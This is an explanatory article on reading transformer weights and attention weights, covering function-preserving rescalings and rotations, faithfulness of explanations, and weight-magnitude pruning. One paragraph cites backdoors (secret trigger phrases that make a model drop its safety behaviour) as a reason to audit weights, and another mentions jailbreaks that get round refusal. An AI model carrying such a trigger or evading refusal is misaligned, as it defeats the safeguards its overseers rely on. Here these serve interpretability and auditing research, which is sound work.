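# What weight magnitudes and attention weights reveal about a language model

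## Weights, attention weights and what it means to read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Almost all of these models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer works by doing arithmetic on large tables of numbers. People who want to know what a model has learned often look directly at these numbers, find the largest ones, and draw conclusions from where they are in the network.

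The word "weight" refers to two kinds of number. A weight in the older sense, also called a parameter, is set by training and stays the same whatever text the model processes. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes anew for each text, and it measures how much one position in the text draws from another. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) uses the word both ways, with "the weights on the values" referring to attention weights and "weight matrix" to a table of parameters. The safest practice is to use "weight" only for parameters and to write "attention weight" in full. Because attention weights can change with the text, a statement about one applies only to a single run of the model on a single text, while a statement about a parameter applies to the model itself.

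### One token through a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer small enough to follow step by step, with a single layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. Its training text includes some academic paper titles in capitals, from which they took the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. The word's last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Suppose the model has reached "IN" and has to predict the next token.

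The first matrix, the embedding, has one row of 256 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "IN" and adds a second vector of 256 numbers to it, which encodes the token's position in the text. This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

Next comes the attention layer, which has four attention heads. A head is one of the parallel units that move information between positions, and each has four weight matrices:

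- The query matrix turns the vector at "IN" into 64 numbers, the query.
- The key matrix turns the vector at "IN", and at every earlier position, into a key of 64 numbers. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and summing gives one score for that position, and a function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights.
- The value matrix turns each position's vector into the 64 numbers that the head will copy from there. The head averages these, using the attention weights as proportions.
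- The output matrix turns the average back into 256 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at "IN".

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that these matrices do two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there and what effect the copy has. An attention map, the table of one head's attention weights for one text, shows where the head attended but not what it copied.

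The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It turns the 256 numbers into 1,024 (the "neurons"), sets every negative one to zero, turns the result back into 256 numbers and adds them to the residual stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the finished vector into 4,096 logits, one raw score for each candidate next token, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

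Because each part only adds to the residual stream, one can split the final logits into each part's contribution. Turner and colleagues did this for "IN". The token and position embedding alone scored "Mrs" highest, the attention layer "ely", and the feed-forward layer "ATION". "E" was the only continuation that all three scored fairly high. Reading off the largest number in each part would have given three wrong tokens, even though the model as a whole gets the word right.

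The model's embedding and unembedding hold about 1.05 million weights each, the four heads about 260,000 in total and the feed-forward layer about 520,000. A text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, produces about 2.1 million attention weights, and each further text of that length produces another 2.1 million. Larger models repeat the pair of layers many times (96 times in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model) and usually rescale the vectors between steps, which this model does not do, but the sequence of operations is otherwise the same.

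### One attention calculation by hand

For a query $q$ and the key $k_j$ at position $j$, each with $d$ entries, the attention weight $a_j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A head at the third position of a text might have a query whose dot products with the three keys are 16, 8 and 0. If the keys have 64 entries, the head divides these products by 8, the square root of 64, to get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head would pass their weighted average, about (0.76, 0.33), to its output matrix.

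Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three attention weights. The exponential magnifies these differences. Without the division by 8, the attention weight on position one would have been 0.9997. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because they suspected that such extreme values left almost no gradient for training. Each attention weight is a share of the total, so it also depends on the scores of the other positions. Adding a fourth position with a score of 2 lowers the attention weight on position one from 0.67 to 0.40, although its query, key and value are unchanged.

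### Why people want to read weights

Most work on the insides of language models studies activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the field has paid little attention to how the weights produce those activations. Attention weights are activations too, and they share the main drawback of showing only what happened on the inputs somebody tried.

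For some purposes that is a serious gap. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor, a secret trigger phrase that makes a model drop its safety behaviour. An auditor who does not know the phrase will probably never feed it to the model, so no activation will reveal it. The auditor often cannot search the training data either, because developers often release a model's weights without it. By July 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 variants of Meta's open model Llama-2 7B, each trained further on data its developer chose. The weights, however, are all in the file, and Turner and colleagues write that they describe the direct effect of one unit on another "in every context in which they appear".

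A weight multiplies an input, but the weight file does not record how often that input is nonzero. A weight also can't be interpreted until one knows what the units it connects represent. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares the job to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the machine instructions and the analyst still has to work out which variable each register holds.

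### The assumption behind the reading

People who interpret a model by its largest numbers assume, usually without saying so, that a large number marks something the model has learned and that the number's position shows what it is. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) notes that early work treated strong attention to a word as a sign that the word mattered to the model's decision, usually without stating this assumption. The original transformer paper had encouraged this idea by suggesting that attention might make models more interpretable and by reporting heads whose behaviour seemed related to sentence structure.

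The assumption has had some successes. Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the weight matrices of very small transformers and found plenty of sensible behaviour by looking for large entries in the products. But they warned that a head's weight for some job may be zero only because another head already does it. Voss and colleagues generally studied the largest weights in an image-recognition network because there were too many small ones to inspect. They said they did not know how much the small weights mattered.

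Another difficulty is that a place in the network may not stand for just one thing, so a number's position may not show what the number is about. Researchers use "feature" to mean a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for one recognisable thing, such as gender or the plural. The textbook example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features joined by weights form circuits, small sub-networks that researchers can study and understand. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could read a circuit by following the large weights from neuron to neuron.

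In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to pack five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more features than it had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. That error is tolerable as long as neighbouring features seldom occur together.

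It is still unclear how far this carries over from toy networks to large models, and Sharkey and colleagues allow that superposition may be a useful picture rather than the literal truth. It would explain why single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, an observation that led Sharkey and colleagues to conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers. Overlapping features can also create interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections that may still be large.

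### Three claims of rising strength

Saying that a model has learned something can mean several things, which need different evidence. Kadem and Zheng describe the discovery of attention heads that link verbs to their direct objects, such as "baked" to "cake". Someone who finds such a head might make any of three claims from the same attention map: that the head matters to the model's output, that it finds direct objects, or that the model has learned how verbs and objects go together.

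Showing that the head matters requires interfering with it, usually by ablation, which means removing or zeroing a part of the model to see what changes. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, but this can push the later layers into states that never occur in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average output over a dataset. If performance drops, the head matters, at least on the inputs tested. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because other pathways can make up for the loss of a head that the intact model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases of such compensation, in which the model's behaviour barely changed.

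Showing that the head **does a particular thing**, here finding direct objects, takes more than a drop in performance. Performance should drop on sentences where the object matters and change little on the rest, and this pattern should hold on sentences that played no part in suggesting the idea. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through a parallel case, a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, one may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, one may say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt built to get round the refusal.

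A claim about function also needs a comparison with a network that has learned nothing. The dead salmon in the 2025 paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. When the random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on them reached nontrivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of correlations tested removes the correlation result. That correction does not help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than the same method finds in a random network, so the paper recommends also running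 every analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

The claim that **the model as a whole has learned** how verbs and objects go together needs the most evidence. The head might find objects perfectly while nothing later in the network uses the result, or the model might handle objects just as well without the head because it has another route. So the evidence has to cover the model's behaviour over a wide range of sentences, including kinds that nobody used in finding the head, and account for other parts that could do the same job or cancel the head's effect. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar bar when they define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. For sentences one can test, it is often easier to observe the model's behaviour than to read its weights. Reading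 the weights is more appealing for inputs that nobody can test, but a claim about the whole model is also hardest to check on those inputs.

### Faithful and plausible

A reading can also be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people tend to conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the program's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case.

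An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones go with the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

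Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating a heat-map over the words of a text, including an attention map, as a claim to test. Erasing the words it marks as most relevant should change the output, while erasing the least relevant should not. By 2020 several experiments had already cast doubt on attention maps as faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg thought more counterexamples would be of little use, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and must fail somewhere. They wanted to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that a method could be judged faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

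They also state an assumption that they found behind many existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. The premise is open to dispute, since two programs may well reach the same answers in different ways. It is much harder to dispute when the two models carry out the same computation and differ only in the weights they use for it.

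## Changes to the weights that leave the model's behaviour the same

Two models can differ in the weights of a single neuron and still behave identically. A ReLU neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose it receives a number $x$ through an incoming weight of 2 and sends its output through an outgoing weight of 3. It contributes 3 × 2$x$, or 6$x$, when $x$ is positive and zero when $x$ is negative. If the weights are 200 and 0.03 instead, it contributes 0.03 × 200$x$, which is also 6$x$, when $x$ is positive and still zero when $x$ is negative. The two versions give the same output for every input, but ranking the weights by size would put the 200 at the top and the 0.03 near the bottom.

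A function-preserving change alters a model's weights but leaves every output the same. Transformers allow several kinds, and each makes a different interpretation of the weights unreliable.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

The order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer doesn't matter. If neurons 5 and 900 swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different sequence. The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues has 1,024 neurons, so the number of equivalent orderings has 2,640 digits. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) counts these freedoms in larger models. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 301 sets of coordinates that can be reordered independently: the residual stream, the neurons of each layer, and two sets inside each head (one shared by the query and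 key, and one for the values). Whole heads can swap places too. Reordering doesn't change the size of any weight, so it only causes problems for readings that depend on position, such as comparing neuron 5 in one model with neuron 5 in another.

Rescaling does change the sizes of weights. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) gives the general form of the 200-and-0.03 example. For any positive $s$, ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by $s$, and dividing all its outgoing weights by $s$, therefore leaves the function unchanged. If the incoming weights have norm (length) $n_1$ and the outgoing ones $n_2$, the product $n_1 n_2$ stays fixed while the ratio $n_1/n_2$ can take any positive value. Terin tried 200 random rescalings on a trained network with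 20 neurons, and the average change in output never exceeded about $10^{-17}$, which is rounding error.

This only works exactly when scaling the activation function's input scales its output by the same factor, which is not true of GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2. Llama-style models allow a different rescaling, because each of their neurons multiplies two incoming signals and only one of them, the gate, passes through a curved function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) points out that one can scale up the weights for the other signal and scale down the outgoing weights to match.

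### Folding in the normalisation gains

Most large models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The next matrix multiplies the result again, so only the product of gain and weight matters. A gain of 10 followed by a weight of 0.2 does the same as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 2. If $\hat{x}$ is the vector after the division, $g$ the gains and $W$ the next matrix, then

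$$\big(\hat{x}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)W = \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W\big)$$

One can therefore multiply each row of $W$ by its gain and set all the gains to 1, which is called folding. Comparing two rows of $W$ before folding leaves out the gains that scale them.

### Inserting a matrix inside an attention head

A head scores position $n$ from position $m$ by multiplying a query and a key:

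$$s_{mn} = \frac{(x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_m\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,x_n^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ act only through their product, $W_Q W_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q A$ and $W_K$ by $W_K (A^{-1})^\top$ gives $W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top$, which is the same product. If $A$ multiplies by 100, the query weights become a hundred times larger and the key weights a hundred times smaller. A general $A$ also mixes the head's 64 query coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a single column of $W_Q$ to stand for anything. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices, which can be replaced by $W_V B$ and $B^{-1} W_O$ for any invertible $B$.

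Kozyra and Bronstein mention that the key bias, a constant vector that some models add to every key, can also be changed freely. Changing it adds the same amount to all the scores from a given position. Attention weights depend only on the differences between those scores, so they stay the same however large the key bias is.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, proved that inserting these matrices and reordering the heads are the only changes that preserve the function of a standard attention layer, except at exceptional weight values. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million weights. That fits a model with 144 heads and two free 64-by-64 matrices per head, which would give 1,179,648 dimensions. On GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, these changes preserved the outputs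 to machine precision, while other changes produced large errors.

Rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, narrows the query-key case. It groups a head's query and key coordinates into pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The score then contains a rotation $R_{m-n}$ between the two matrices, $x_m W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^\top x_n^\top$, and $A$ no longer meets its inverse directly. They still cancel if $A$ can move past every such rotation, and in a plane the only matrices that can do so are themselves rotations combined with a scaling. Each pair of coordinates therefore allows a block of the form

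$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

A head with 64 coordinates has 32 pairs with two free numbers each, so 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) independently reached the same restriction and proved that no other freedom remains on the query-key side. Mixing one rotary pair with another would change the model's behaviour, so it makes sense to ask what a particular pair does. The size of a pair's weights is still arbitrary, because one can enlarge the query side and shrink the key side to compensate. The rotation doesn't apply to the value and output matrices, so they keep their full freedom.

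### Rotating the residual stream

The largest change of this kind applies to the whole model. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues, 2024) showed that one can rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one with $QQ^\top = I$). Each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $WQ$, and each matrix that reads from it becomes $Q^\top W$. The stream changes from $x$ to $xQ$, but a reading matrix computes $xQQ^\top W = xW$, so every head and neuron works with the same numbers as before. Rotation preserves length, so it doesn't affect the division in RMSNorm. RMSNorm's gains scale coordinates differently, so one first has to fold them into the matrices that read from the stream. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction of the stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*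 (2026) describes how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves an RMSNorm. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that one can combine these changes across a whole transformer block, rotating the stream, changing the basis inside every head and reordering the neurons all at once.

Rotation can replace one large weight with many small ones. If a neuron reads one coordinate of a 256-dimensional stream with a weight of 1 and ignores the other 255, a suitable rotation produces an equivalent neuron that reads all 256 with weights of 0.0625. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove outlying values, so that the models can run on numbers rounded to 4 bits.

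One can't rotate the neurons of a feed-forward layer in the same way, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and would give a different output if the neurons were mixed first. In this respect a neuron is a better-defined unit than a coordinate of the residual stream, even though it often responds to several unrelated things.

### What to do before reading any weight

Four steps remove most of this arbitrariness. Software already exists for several of them, notably in TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models.

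1. Fold every normalisation gain into the matrix that follows it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has a function for this.
2. Centre the weights. In a model with LayerNorm, the mean of the residual stream never matters, so one can subtract the mean from every matrix that writes to the stream. The library's notes, under *further comments*, give this reason and apply a similar one to the unembedding: adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities alone. According to TransformerLens, centring the unembedding therefore changes the logits but not the log probabilities.
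3. Normalise each ReLU neuron by scaling its incoming weights to norm 1 and multiplying its outgoing weights by the old norm. The neuron with weights 2 and 3 and the neuron with weights 200 and 0.03 both become 1 and 6. An alternative is to balance the two sides, which gives about 2.45 for each weight in both cases.
4. Inside a head, compare products instead of factors. As TransformerLens explains in its documentation of the attention component, a head's output depends on the value matrix times the output matrix, and on neither matrix individually. The query and key matrices call for the same treatment, with the rotation included in a rotary model.

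These steps still leave the rotation of the residual stream arbitrary, so later analysis should still rely on quantities that rotation preserves. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the fact that rotation preserves a matrix's overall norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting norms and the angles between vectors.

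| Change | What it can alter | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or heads | The place of each weight | The size of each weight, and any statistic that ignores order |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Every weight into and out of the neuron | The direction of its incoming weights; incoming norm times outgoing norm |
| Folding a gain | Every weight that reads that coordinate | Gain times weight |
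| Matrix between query and key | The entries and norms of both matrices | Their product, the scores and the attention weights |
| Matrix between value and output | The entries and norms of both matrices | Their product |
| Rotating the residual stream | Every entry of the matrices that read or write | Norms, angles, and products that run from one neuron or token to another |

All of these changes leave attention maps the same, apart from the numbering of the heads. This objection therefore doesn't apply to attention maps, though very different maps can still lead to the same output. Quantities that stay constant under these changes can also help detect copied models. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) gives a query-key change that is compatible with rotary encoding, and detects model reuse from signatures that such changes don't affect.

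### A test on networks that store pictures

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how badly these changes can mislead a program that reads weights. They trained 480 tiny networks, each with 32 ReLU neurons. Each network stores a picture of one shape (a circle, square, diamond, triangle, cross or ring) by computing whether a point with given coordinates lies inside it. A simple classifier learned to identify the shape from 28 statistics of the weights, such as their averages, spread and extremes. It was right on 96.7% of 120 test networks.

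For each test network, the team made a copy with the neurons reordered and each neuron rescaled by a power of two between 1/16 and 16. The copies produced the same pictures, with outputs differing by at most $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$, whereas shuffling the weights destroys what a network does. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.7% on the original networks to 24.2% on the copies, where guessing would give 16.7%. It misclassified 87 networks that it had previously got right and corrected none of its earlier mistakes. Reordering alone left accuracy at 96.7%, while rescaling alone reduced it to 21.7%, so rescaling caused nearly all of the drop. A neural network built to ignore the order of the neurons also fell from 96.7% to 20.0%.

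The control classifier used the same statistics, computed after normalising every neuron. It scored 97.5% on both the originals and the copies, and none of its predictions changed. Another classifier used each network's output at 81 points instead of its weights, and scored 100% on both sets.

Normalising the weights alone does not ensure an accurate reading. When Cha and colleagues normalised and sorted the weights and supplied them as one long list, the classifier was just as unaffected by the changes but reached only 71.7% accuracy. Training on rescaled copies helped the order-blind network, which then scored 95.0% on the copies. This training worked less well on a harder task with 1,000 networks that stored handwritten digits. Accuracy on the copies was 55.5%, and 38% of predictions still changed between original and copy.

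Accuracy also fell much less in another case. Some networks that store colour photographs use sine neurons, and adding a whole period to a sine neuron's bias doesn't change its output. A shift of one period lowered the accuracy of one published reader of such networks only from 57.8% to 57.6%, although it changed 7.3% of the individual predictions. A shift of three periods changed 22.0% of them and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. How much accuracy a reader loses evidently depends on the reader and on the size of the change, and all of these networks are far smaller and simpler than a language model.

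In a separate study, Cha and colleagues gave the shape networks to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the weights printed as text. Each model answered three times about each of 60 original networks and three times about each copy, for a total of 720 answers. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3% on the originals to 81.1% on the copies, and Sol's fell from 86.7% to 79.4%. The 95% intervals for both drops exclude zero. But even two answers to the same prompt about an original disagreed 13.3% of the time for Astra and 16.7% for Sol. An answer about an original and an answer about its copy disagreed 15.7% of the time for Astra and 20.9% for Sol.

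The team chose its main test before collecting the answers. The test looked for any change in the distribution of answers and gave p = 0.162 for both models. Only 9 networks for Astra and 13 for Sol could affect the result, because for most networks all six answers agreed, or all but one did. So the seven-point drop is suggestive, and the lack of significance is not evidence that the rescaling leaves the models' answers unaffected.

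### Gradients have the same defect

Some researchers rank the parts of a model by gradients instead of sizes, but rescaling the weights can change these rankings too. The gradient of a weight measures how fast the model's error changes as that weight moves, which seems closer to what the model does than the weight's size. Multiplying a head's query matrix by $c$ and dividing its key matrix by $c$ divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$. Kim proved that choosing a suitable $c$ for each head can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as none of the gradients involved is zero.

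In 66 tests on text classifiers, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after such a rescaling. In the median test, the two lists had one head in common. The worst result came from ELECTRA, a language model that Kim tested on judging film reviews. Kim deleted the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from two versions of the model that made identical predictions, and four of the 22 heads differed between the versions. The version with the originally trained weights then scored 50.92%, while the other scored 94.84%. Balancing each pair of matrices beforehand led to the same heads being selected in both versions, although Kim warns that deleting them can still harm accuracy. Ranking heads by ablation gave the same top three in all 66 tests, as expected, because ablation measures only what the model computes.

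### Why training does not choose at random

In these experiments, researchers rescaled the weights on purpose. Someone who defends interpreting weight magnitudes can reply, with good reason, that ordinary training would hardly ever leave a neuron with weights of 200 and 0.03.

Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$, and its effect depends only on the product $ab$. *Your Query Is My Key* (Sidharth SS, 2026) shows that the gradients $G_a$ and $G_b$ satisfy $aG_a = bG_b$ for any data and any measure of error. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $a$ at the rate $-G_a$ and $b$ at the rate $-G_b$, so $a^2$ changes at the rate $-2aG_a$ and $b^2$ at the rate $-2bG_b$. These rates are equal, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. A neuron that starts with two weights of similar size therefore cannot drift to 200 and 0.03, because $a^2 - b^2$ would have to reach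 about 40,000. This is one case of a 2021 theorem by Kunin and colleagues, summarised in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), that idealised gradient descent conserves a quantity for each continuous change to the weights that preserves the model's function.

Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With decay at rate $\lambda$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = -2(aG_a - bG_b) - 2\lambda(a^2 - b^2) = -2\lambda(a^2 - b^2)$$

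The first term vanishes because of the identity, and the neuron's initial imbalance decays exponentially. Balancing the weights also minimises the sum of squares that weight decay penalises, for a given product of the weights. The sum is about 40,000 for weights of 200 and 0.03, 13 for weights of 2 and 3, and 12 for the balanced pair at 2.45 each. With many incoming and outgoing weights, the same argument applies to the norms of the two sets. Once the norms are equal, each is the square root of their product, which rescaling doesn't change. The size of a neuron's weights then reflects the strength of its contribution, as people assume when they prune a model by deleting its smallest weights.

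Sidharth SS also gives the identity in matrix form for a head without rotary encoding, $W_Q^\top G_Q = G_K^\top W_K$. By the same steps, weight decay drives $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$ to zero. This fixes the relative sizes of the query and key matrices, but applying the same rotation to both still leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so their individual entries remain arbitrary. Weight decay doesn't fix the rotation of the residual stream either, because rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The weight decay argument therefore supports interpreting norms, but does little to support interpreting single entries of the matrices connected to the residual stream.

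The paired matrices in real models seem to be roughly balanced already. Kim examined eight public models and found that balancing these matrices took scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077, whereas Cha and colleagues applied factors of up to 16. Kim instead concludes that the scale is already somewhat arbitrary in published models, and has evidence that small imbalances can matter. Mildly rescaling the value and output matrices in a paraphrase classifier changed which heads a gradient ranking removed, and the two pruned versions differed in accuracy by 17.89 percentage points. For the film reviews, the gap stayed below one point.

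There are also reasons to expect exceptions. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. The identity $aG_a = bG_b$ still holds under Adam, but the weights no longer move at the rates $-G_a$ and $-G_b$, so $a^2 - b^2$ need not stay fixed even without weight decay. The published weights may also differ from those that training produced. Kim lists compression methods that equalise weight ranges between layers, shift scale from activations into weights, or rotate the residual stream, all without changing what the model computes. Someone who downloads a model often can't tell whether its weights have been changed in these ways, so it is safer to normalise them first. On the shape networks, normalising did not reduce the classifier's accuracy even when nobody had altered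 the weights.

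## Judging a weight by its size

Even in a model with carefully normalised weights, a large weight may contribute very little, because its contribution also depends on the input it multiplies. Suppose a neuron computes $y = 5a + 0.2b$, where $a$ is usually near 0.01 and $b$ is usually near 10. The weight of 5 then contributes about 0.05 to $y$, while the weight of 0.2 contributes about 2, forty times as much. Ranking the two weights by size would therefore give the wrong order for their contributions.

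The inputs to a large language model's weights often differ greatly in size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding that models with more than about 6 billion weights develop a few internal coordinates with values about 100 times larger than typical ones. A small weight applied to one of these coordinates can therefore contribute more to the output than a large weight applied to an ordinary one.

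Most of the evidence on weight size comes from pruning. Researchers guess which weights matter least, remove them, and test the guess by measuring how much worse the model performs.

### Three scores for the importance of a weight

The simplest score is the weight's absolute value, $|w|$. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the lowest scores and needs no data.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much the model's error $L$ would rise if one deleted the weight. For small changes $\delta w_i$ to the weights,

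$$\delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$ and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves. If training has reached a minimum of the error, the gradients are zero and the first sum vanishes. The last sum covers interactions between weights, and the method ignores it. Deleting a weight changes it by $-w_i$, which leaves

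$$s_i = \tfrac12\,h_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

This is the weight's saliency, half the curvature times the squared weight. If the error of the neuron above is half the squared difference between $y$ and its target, the curvature for each weight is the square of that weight's input. The weight of 5 has a saliency of ½ × 0.0001 × 25 = 0.00125, and the weight of 0.2 has a saliency of ½ × 100 × 0.04 = 2. The smaller weight now correctly ranks first.

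Ignoring the interactions can still cause mistakes. If a neuron computes $3a - 3b$ and its two inputs are always equal, each weight has a high saliency, but deleting both would not change the output. Hassibi and Stork introduced a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. This method includes the interactions and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. They also warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because a low error can depend on small ones.

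Second derivatives are expensive to compute for billions of weights. Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues proposed, needs only the weights and a small sample of text. For the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$ over all the tokens in the sample. With a single token, the two weights in the example score 0.05 and 2, which are their actual contributions. Half the square of each score gives the saliencies again, 0.00125 and 2. Sun and colleagues point out that this holds generally: Wanda amounts to applying Optimal Brain Damage to each neuron separately, with the error in that neuron's own output in place of the error of the whole model.

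Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change which weights Wanda deletes. The scores of the neuron's incoming weights all change by the same factor, and the scores of its outgoing weights stay the same.

### What pruning showed

Magnitude pruning worked well on the image-recognition networks of the 2010s. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) deleted every weight below a threshold, retrained the network to let the remaining weights compensate, and repeated the two steps. This cut AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy.

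This success depended heavily on the retraining. Without it, Han and colleagues could delete only about half the weights before accuracy fell. Deletions beyond that point therefore show that retraining could compensate for losing those weights, but they don't show that the original network made no use of them.

Retraining a language model is often too expensive, and magnitude pruning does much worse without it. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of Meta's LLaMA models and measured the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

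| Model | Unpruned | Half deleted by size | Half deleted by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |

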